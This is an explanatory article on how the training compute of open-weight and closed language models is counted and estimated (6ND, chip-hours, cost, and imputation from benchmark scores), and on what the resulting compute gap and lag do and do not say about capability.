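# Training-compute gaps between open-weight and closed frontier models

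## Why compare open-weight and closed models by training compute?

A large language model is a program that produces text. During training, it stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The developer of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4 or Meta's Llama 3.1, publishes these parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model. The developer may still keep the training data and code private. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface.

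Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. The distance between the two groups therefore roughly determines how long a new capability, useful or dangerous, stays under a few companies' control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page carries an example from October 2026. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI models, and most of the estimates below are its own.)

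Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by giving both the same tests. The alternative is to compare the amount of compute used to train them.

### What training compute is

A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. Large recent models took between about 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A single chip that sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need a little over 300 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

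Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. The compute required is proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used for each token.

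Many models use only some of their parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on that model series, describes the larger version, V4-Pro. Each layer sends a token to six of 384 experts, plus one additional expert that handles every token. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, but only 49 billion, about 3%, are active for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters rather than the total, so a very large model can take fairly little compute to train.

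After pre-training, a model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Post-training is all the training after that. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding. It trained each one on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. DeepSeek then trained one final model to match the specialists' output probabilities. From here on, "training compute" means only the compute used in the final training run. Experiments and abandoned runs count as research compute.

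### Why compute should predict capability at all

During pre-training, developers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Loss falls smoothly as compute increases, along a curve that researchers call a scaling law. A common form is L = E + A·C^(−b), where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and b are constants that researchers fit to small training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the loss above E. The gains shrink in absolute terms, but they are regular enough for developers to extrapolate from small runs to a large one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits OpenAI and Google with developing scaling laws, and treats the benefit of more compute as the main lesson of the last decade of AI.

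The curve assumes that a developer divides its compute sensibly between parameters and tokens. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 give an optimal ratio, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that recent models used about 20 times more data per parameter. This makes commercial sense because a smaller model costs less to run, but it means that part of the training compute goes toward making the model cheaper to use rather than more capable.

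Users care whether a model can do a task, not what its loss is. The usual evidence is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmark scores as following a rough S-curve as compute increases: flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat again near full marks. A single benchmark can therefore only separate models on the steep part of its curve.

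The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the approach of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one scale (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners can compare students who took different exams as long as enough students took more than one of them. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper the slope, the more a small difference in capability changes the score near that point. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the benchmark scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number leaves things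 out. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involves images.

Compute plays no part in the fit, so any relation between compute and ECI is a finding and not something the method builds in. Meta's first LLaMA models, a family of four that came out on the same day in February 2023, make a fairly clean case. These are the figures in Epoch AI's data:

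| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 4.0 × 10²² | 95.6 |
| LLaMA-13B | 7.8 × 10²² | 99.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 106.6 |
| LLaMA-65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 109.3 |

From the smallest model to the largest, compute rises almost fourteenfold and the ECI rises by about 14 points, or 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. This slope is approximate because each score is uncertain by several points. The ordering matches what a scaling law would predict when the developer and methods stay the same.

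### One ratio and two lags

The compute gap is the training compute of a closed model divided by that of an open-weight model. Its size depends heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Llama 3.1-405B, an unusually large open-weight model from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the gap is tenfold. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024 with a higher ECI than the Llama model, took only 3.3 × 10²⁴, which makes the gap about 115-fold. Any statement of the compute gap therefore has to specify whether it compares the largest models or the best ones.

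The compute lag is the time between the release of the first closed model trained with a given amount of compute and the release of the first open-weight model trained with at least that much. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The first open-weight model in Epoch AI's data to use that much was Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, so the lag was 16 months.

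If closed developers increase their training compute by a constant factor g each year, a compute ratio of r between closed and open-weight models corresponds to a lag of log(r) / log(g) years. A tenfold gap is a lag of about 20 months if g = 4 and about 40 months if g = 2. The lag can therefore lengthen while the ratio stays the same, if closed developers' compute starts growing more slowly.

A score-based lag is measured like a compute lag, but with a benchmark score instead of a number of FLOP. GPT-4's ECI is 126.2 in Epoch AI's table of the capability frontier, and the first open-weight model there to pass it was again Llama 3.1-405B, at 129.0. The two lags are identical in this case, partly by chance, because the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's compute need not be the first to match its score. Epoch AI estimates that the score-based lag averaged about four months by early 2026,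 far shorter than any comparison of training compute would suggest.

### The case for and against compute as a yardstick

Compute has a true zero and equal units, so "ten times as much" has a definite meaning. ECI has neither. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the fit, so differences between models' scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Compute also has no ceiling. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. ECI has no maximum either, but it can distinguish the best models only as long as people keep building harder tests.

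A developer may be able to raise its model's scores by training towards a test, but it cannot raise its training compute that way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, compared the results of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported with its results on CAISI's own suite, which includes non-public tests. CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro one percentage point behind Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions (90% against 91%), but 16 points behind on PortBench, a private software test (44% against 60%). The difference shows how much a score-based comparison can depend on who picks the tests, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained towards the public ones, because PortBench also demands different skills.

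Finally, training compute can be estimated before a run starts, while a benchmark score requires a finished model. The developer has to choose the number of parameters and tokens and secure chips beforehand. A legislature can therefore use a FLOP threshold to set duties for a model before it is trained, as the European Union did in its AI Act.

The first objection is that compute is an input, and developers can use it inefficiently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in training, about ten times as much as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month. Yet Grok 3 has a lower ECI, at 139 compared with Claude's 142. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 was inefficient for its size.

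Closed developers also rarely disclose training compute, so the measure is weakest for frontier models, where people most want to use it. Epoch AI's data from spring 2026 has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 "Speculative".

The same amount of training compute also produces a more capable model each year. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, took an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with 4.2 × 10²⁴ for the older DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet after pre-training alone, V4-Flash scored higher on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4*, though it did worse on some coding and mathematics tests. The paper attributes the improvement to architecture, data quality and training methods. Comparisons of training compute across years have to correct for such improvements.

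### A puzzle

DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026. Its pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the active parameter and token counts that DeepSeek disclosed. GPT-4, released three years earlier, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice as much. Based on compute alone, V4-Pro should be slightly weaker than GPT-4.

V4-Pro is far stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI puts it at 149.2 on the ECI, 23 points above GPT-4's 126.2. On the abstract reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, for which Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, the expected scores are about 2% for GPT-4 and about 69% for V4-Pro. At the LLaMA family's rate of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 23-point gain would have required roughly 80 times GPT-4's compute, but DeepSeek used less than half as much compute as GPT-4.

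Errors in the data could account for some of this, though probably not much. V4-Pro's public benchmark scores may overstate its ability, but CAISI, whose suite includes private tests, still found it about as capable as GPT-5. The estimate of GPT-4's compute could also be wrong, since OpenAI never published the figure. If the estimate is ten times too high, V4-Pro used between four and five times GPT-4's compute. At the LLaMA rate, that would account for about 8 points and leave 15 unexplained. Better methods, heavier post-training and learning from other models' outputs could plausibly explain the rest, and the pre-training figure does not measure any of them.

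## How is compute counted when a developer discloses the details?

When a developer discloses a model's active parameters and training tokens, the usual way to estimate training compute is to multiply the two numbers together and then by six. Using DeepSeek's published numbers for V4-Pro, this gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second method starts from the chips used and how long they ran, and requires no knowledge of the model. If a developer publishes enough for both methods, readers can check one result against the other.

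### Six operations per parameter per token

Almost all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying vectors by matrices. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the entries of the matrices are the model's parameters. Multiplying a vector by a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns takes a million multiplications, one per parameter, and just under a million additions to sum the products. That is about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

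Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. It runs from the last layer to the first and involves two calculations at every matrix. One finds how the loss depends on the matrix's inputs, because the layer before it needs that result. This is another multiplication of a vector by a matrix of the same size, so it costs 2 FLOP per parameter. The other finds how the loss depends on the parameters themselves, which takes one multiplication per parameter and one addition to a running total for the batch. The backward pass therefore costs 4N FLOP per token, and the two passes together cost 6N. For D training tokens:

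C ≈ 6ND

Updating the parameters adds little, because it happens only once per batch and a batch contains millions of tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, because an expert that the router doesn't select performs no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which 104.2 billion are active, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Using the total for N would overstate its compute 27-fold.

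Even the active count depends on which parameters are included. A model looks up the vector for each incoming token in a table of parameters. Because a lookup involves no multiplication, *KITE* (2026), a paper on a transformer design for AI agents, excludes this table from its active count. It also excludes the output matrix, which scores every possible next token and does require a multiplication. The vocabulary size and vector length in the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* imply that the table and the matrix would each have about 1.1 billion parameters, so the choice of what to exclude changes K3's active count by 1 or 2%.

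### The counts for six models

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | about 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | over 32 trillion | over 9.4 × 10²⁴ |
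| Kimi K3 | 104.2 billion | no figure | unknown |

Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, which means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. The formula gives the same 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Meta reported. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on that model, gives a total of 1.04 trillion parameters, more than twice Llama's. But K2 took only about a thirteenth as much compute, because it uses 32 billion of them per token and the two models saw almost the same amount of text. (A more detailed table in the report has 32.6 billion active parameters, which raises the count by 2%.)

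For V4-Pro, "over 32 trillion" tokens gives a lower bound. The slightly higher figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ corresponds to 33 trillion tokens.

### Chips, hours and utilization

The second method multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 45% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

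Developers also use this calculation to plan a model. For A.X K2, a Korean model with 33 billion active parameters, the developer expected to have 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it converted this into a fixed compute budget and designed the model to fit. The B200's peak is about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so the chips could perform at most 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 70 days. At 40% utilization, the budget would be 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for about 14 trillion tokens. At 30%, it would cover fewer than 11 trillion. The developer also included a component that stabilized training but slowed it by about 5%, the kind of choice that adds chip-hours but leaves 6ND almost unchanged.

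DeepSeek-V3's disclosures can be used to check one method against the other. DeepSeek reported that pre-training took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The token count gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilization of 35%. That is ordinary for a large run, so the two disclosures are consistent.

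The check is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, just like a 16-bit one, but the H800 can perform twice as many of them per second. V3's training used only 17% of the chip's 8-bit peak. Suppose an analyst knew the chip-hours but not the token count, and assumed 40% utilization. The estimate would be 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak, about 15% too high, or 7.6 × 10²⁴ using the 8-bit peak, more than twice the real figure. Low-precision arithmetic therefore doesn't affect the token method but can make the hardware method wrong by a factor of two. The problem is likely to grow as developers move to even smaller formats. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes using 4-bit parameters with 8-bit intermediate values from the fine-tuning stage onward.

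Llama 3.1-405B is a better test because Meta published its utilization (38 to 43%) as well as its chip-hours (30.84 million on H100s). Together these figures give 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10 to 25% above the count from tokens. Some of the difference is probably time lost to failures and restarts, which the chip-hours may include but the utilization figures leave out.

### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

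K3 has the most active parameters of any mixture-of-experts model in the table, so it could well have taken the most compute of them to train. Calculating the figure requires knowing how many tokens Moonshot trained it on. The launch post and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), don't give that number, and neither does codepointer's detailed account of the report.

Training K3 takes about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens. Its training compute would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 trillion tokens and match that of Llama 3.1-405B at about 61 trillion.

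Moonshot's earlier choices narrow the estimate a little. If K3 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as V4-Pro's. With V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, it would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K2 was trained on about 480 tokens per active parameter, and the same ratio for K3 would mean 50 trillion tokens and 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K3's training compute therefore seems likely to be between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Moonshot's disclosures don't rule out values outside this range.

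Moonshot's statement that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 does not establish how much compute K3's training used. According to codepointer, it means that on fitted scaling curves, K3's design reaches K2's loss with 2.5 times less compute. That would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Moonshot presumably trained K3 with far more.

### What the formula leaves out

The largest omission is attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. 6ND covers the parameters in attention layers but not the comparisons these layers make between tokens, which involve no parameters. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) counts 2dL² operations for one attention head, where L is the length of the sequence in tokens and d is the length of the vectors that the head compares. Each operation is a multiplication and an addition, so the total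 is 4dL² FLOP. If the training software skips comparisons with later tokens, about half of this drops out, leaving 2dL FLOP per token for each head in the forward pass. Including the backward pass roughly triples both this figure and the 2N FLOP per token for the parameters, so their ratio stays the same.

In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers work this way. Each has 96 heads, and d is about 128. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, the comparisons add about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per token to a forward pass of 2.1 × 10¹¹, or 2%. For sequences of a million tokens, they add about three times as much compute as the rest of the forward pass. The other 69 layers use a kind of attention that needs less compute because it keeps a running summary of fixed size. Based on Chen and colleagues' operation counts, these layers add less than 1% at any length.

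The total error in 6ND depends on how much of the training used long sequences. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes and Oratis's notes on the technical report, describes a training schedule that lengthened the sequences from 8,000 tokens to a million in four stages. If 5% of K3's tokens were in million-token sequences, its compute would be about 15% higher than 6ND. In a milder case, extending DeepSeek-V3's context to 128,000 tokens took 119,000 chip-hours, 4.5% of what pre-training took.

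K2 uses full attention in every layer, so attention adds significant compute at shorter sequence lengths. Moonshot calculated that doubling K2's attention heads from 64 to 128 would increase the FLOP needed to run it at a length of 128,000 tokens by 83%. This implies that attention accounts for roughly 83% of the arithmetic at that length, about five times as much as everything else. But most of K2's pre-training used sequences of 4,096 tokens, where attention's comparisons between tokens require 1/32 as much arithmetic per token and add at most about 15% to the rest.

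Smaller design features can also add to training compute. K3 has connections that let each layer use the outputs of much earlier layers, and Raschka estimates in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that these account for about 4% of training compute.

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them again later. Recomputing everything would add a second forward pass, raising the total by a third, from 6ND to 8ND FLOP. Most developers recompute only the parts that take little compute. By convention, training compute excludes recomputation because it doesn't add to what the model learns. An analyst using the hardware method has to check that the utilization figure also excludes it.

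D has to be the number of tokens processed in training, not the size of the dataset, because a model does the same arithmetic on repeated text as on new text. Going over a dataset four times takes four times the compute of going over it once. *Kimi K2* gives 15.5 trillion for both the dataset size and the tokens processed, so the distinction makes no difference for K2.

What repetition does affect is how much the model learns from the compute. In one experiment, Moonshot continued training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave an accuracy of 23.8%. One pass over ten rephrased versions, which takes about the same amount of training compute, gave 28.9%. (The compute another model spends on writing the rephrased text is not part of 6ND either.)

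Apart from the choice of which parameters to count, nearly all these omissions make the actual operation count higher than 6ND. Together they might amount to 10 to 30% for a typical run. A difference that size matters for a model close to a legal threshold, but hardly at all when one model used ten times as much compute as another.

### Models that continue an earlier run

Developers often build a new version of a model by training an old one further. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to pre-train K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. The additional run took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting only that run would make K2.5's compute slightly lower than K2's, even though K2.5 builds on all of K2's training. The sensible count is cumulative, which gives 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly double K2's figure. For comparisons of the compute needed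 to create different models from scratch, this is the only count that doesn't depend on how a developer divided its training into releases.

The correction is much smaller for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 840 billion more tokens to make V3.1, and on roughly 945 billion more when it gave V3.2 a new attention mechanism. This brings the total to 16.6 trillion tokens and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 12% more than V3 alone. Epoch AI's estimate for V3.2 is higher, at 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training could account for much of the difference, since DeepSeek reported that it cost more than a tenth as much as pre-training.

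Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Raschka found that the model keeps K3's 69 less compute-intensive attention layers and changes the other 24 so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions. DeepSeek added the same kind of attention to V3.2 by continuing an earlier run. If Moonshot likewise continued training K3, the compute for K3.1 Pro is K3's unknown total plus the compute for the extra training.

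## How is a closed model's compute estimated without disclosure?

Developers of closed models rarely publish token counts, active parameters or chip-hours, so analysts estimate compute from indirect evidence, such as a rumored cluster size, an executive's remark about cost, the price per token, or the model's test scores. The better estimates are probably right to within a factor of two or three. For most closed models since early 2025, estimates are much weaker or don't exist.

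### Chips, days and utilization

Analysts can apply the hardware formula to a closed model if they can find or guess the inputs. If the developer hasn't disclosed utilization, they usually use a value from comparable models of the same period. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for Epoch AI's database of models, describes this practice.

A missing number format can add more error to a compute estimate than a missing utilization rate. MedBERT's developers reported training their medical language model for a week on one V100 chip, but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. According to Epoch AI, these missing details could change the compute estimate fourfold.

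OpenAI never published the figures needed to calculate GPT-4's training compute. Unconfirmed reports put its cluster at 20,000 to 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. If they ran for 90 days at 40% utilization, they performed between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. Varying the utilization from 30 to 50% widens the range to between 1.5 and 3.0 × 10²⁵. That is still narrow, but it depends on the secondhand reports about the cluster being accurate and the run lasting 90 days.

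xAI has said more about its hardware than most closed developers. It trained Grok 3 on about 100,000 H100s, and three months at 40% utilization would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk, and labeled the figure "High-precision". The more recent figure of 3.5 × 10²⁶ is about a quarter lower.

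The main clue to Grok 4's training compute was xAI's statement that it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3, which Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3's resources and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. It put total compute at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, these estimates imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is above the usual range, or 29% of their peak 8-bit speed. So either xAI used 8-bit numbers for much of the run or one of the estimates is somewhat off.

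The true total could well be lower. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If xAI used as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but at a quarter to a third of the utilization, Grok 4 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI acknowledges that xAI's public statements are often vague. Even so, Grok 4 was the largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026.

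### From dollars to operations

A training cost can stand in for chip-time, because dividing it by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours:

C = (cost / price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $40 million, at $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilization with 16-bit numbers, training took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With $80 million, $2 per hour, 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, the estimate is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of 13, although no input changes by more than a factor of two.

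Anthropic described the cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in similar terms, and Epoch AI converted this into a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 3.3 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's May 2026 table is the geometric mean of those limits. It is a reasonable central guess, but Anthropic's description is equally consistent with 2 or 5 × 10²⁵.

A remark about cost also doesn't specify what the speaker counted. The figure might cover only the final run, or it might include post-training and failed attempts, and a company that owns its chips may value an hour of chip time at less than the rental price. Amodei did say that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so estimates based on his figure don't need to account for the cost of a larger teacher model.

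Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on its known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud provider. Some developers disclose only how a model's compute compares with another model's. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the estimate for GPT-4 is right. Any error in the GPT-4 estimate therefore carries over to estimates derived from it. Epoch AI raised the Inflection-2.5 figure to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP because Inflection AI had reported that much for the weaker Inflection-2.

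### Imputation from benchmark scores

When nothing is known about a closed model's hardware or cost, researchers can still estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. This method, called imputation, uses the amount of compute other models needed to reach the same scores. Epoch AI used it for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, among others, in its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

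The procedure starts from a set of models with known training compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a sigmoid, or S-curve, to these models' scores. In its simplest form this is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here, s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and k is the steepness of the curve. Solving for x gives x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k, so each of the closed model's scores yields an estimate of its compute. The final figure is the median of these estimates across all available benchmarks.

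Taking the median limits the error from tests on which the model scores close to 100%. If k is 2, raising a score from 50% to 52% raises the compute estimate by about 10%, but raising it from 95% to 97% raises the estimate by 85%. A few faulty questions could shift a score by two points.

The choice of reference models matters more, because methods improve over time and a curve fitted to old models would give estimates that are too high. Epoch AI therefore kept only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. To do this, it fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models alone and kept other models only if they scored higher than the curve predicted for their compute.

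To measure the error, Epoch AI left out models with known compute, fitted the curves to the rest and used them to estimate the missing compute values. It also left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
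| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 times too high |

The average error is a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. This is based on only seven predictions, all for open-weight models. The error could be larger for closed models if their developers use different methods.

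Epoch AI doesn't impute compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This extra computation raises their scores but isn't part of training, so curves fitted to ordinary models don't apply. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, so an analyst who ignored them would overestimate compute about tenfold. Epoch AI also didn't impute compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because it came out later than the other models in the exercise and better methods had probably reduced the compute it needed.

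### Why imputed compute can't settle who is more efficient

DeepSeek-V2 has the largest error in the table. It was efficient for its time and scored as well as a typical reference model with 4.6 times its compute. DeepSeek published the details, so the discrepancy is recognizable as an imputation error. If V2 had been closed, its training compute would have been recorded as 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its efficiency would have looked ordinary.

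Compute imputed from a model's scores can't be used to measure how efficiently the model used its compute. Suppose the scores depend on the model's compute C multiplied by its efficiency e. The analyst doesn't know e and has to use the reference models' efficiency, e₀, so the imputed compute is C × e / e₀. Calculating the model's efficiency from this figure gives e₀, whatever the true value of e.

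Suppose a closed developer used 10²⁶ FLOP and was three times as efficient as the developers of the reference models. Imputing its compute from benchmark scores would give 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A comparison with open-weight models would then show a compute gap three times too large and no difference in efficiency. If the closed developer were instead a third as efficient, imputation would give 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the comparison would again show no difference in efficiency. A compute gap based on imputed figures is a score gap expressed in FLOP. Epoch AI therefore tells users in its documentation to leave these figures out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

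The assumption probably failed for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI first imputed 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its scores, but its current estimate is 3.8 × 10²⁶, about six times as much. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, a training run of that size would cost about $530 million. That is close to Epoch AI's expectation that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million. If the higher figure is right, GPT-4.5 gained much less on benchmarks from its compute than the reference models did, so the imputed figure was too low.

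### Size from prices, speed and memory

Compute can also be estimated by estimating the number of parameters and then applying 6ND. The speed of the developer's service gives some evidence of the model's size, because the chips have to read the active parameters from memory each time they generate a token. A server with eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes per second. A dense model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so the server could generate at most about 130 tokens per second for any one user. With 400 billion parameters, the limit would be about 67.

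Memory capacity limits the total number of parameters, because every expert has to be stored even if a token doesn't use it. A server with 640 gigabytes of memory, some of which it needs for the text it is processing, couldn't hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. Spreading the model over several servers tends to make it slower or more expensive to run. Prices also help in estimating a model's size, because a company is unlikely to charge less than its costs for long.

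Epoch AI used GPT-4o's price of $10 per million tokens and its speed of 100 to 150 tokens per second to estimate that it had about 200 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives a guess of around 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, allowing for a large markup in Anthropic's price. It also notes that the service hardly slowed down even with 100,000 tokens of context.

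With 15 trillion training tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, a 400-billion-parameter model would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI imputed the same figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its scores. The match is partly luck, since Anthropic hasn't published the token count and 30 trillion tokens would double the result. The model's size is also uncertain, because speed doesn't depend on size alone. A provider can make a model faster by using more chips, compressing the parameters or having a small model draft tokens for the large one to check.

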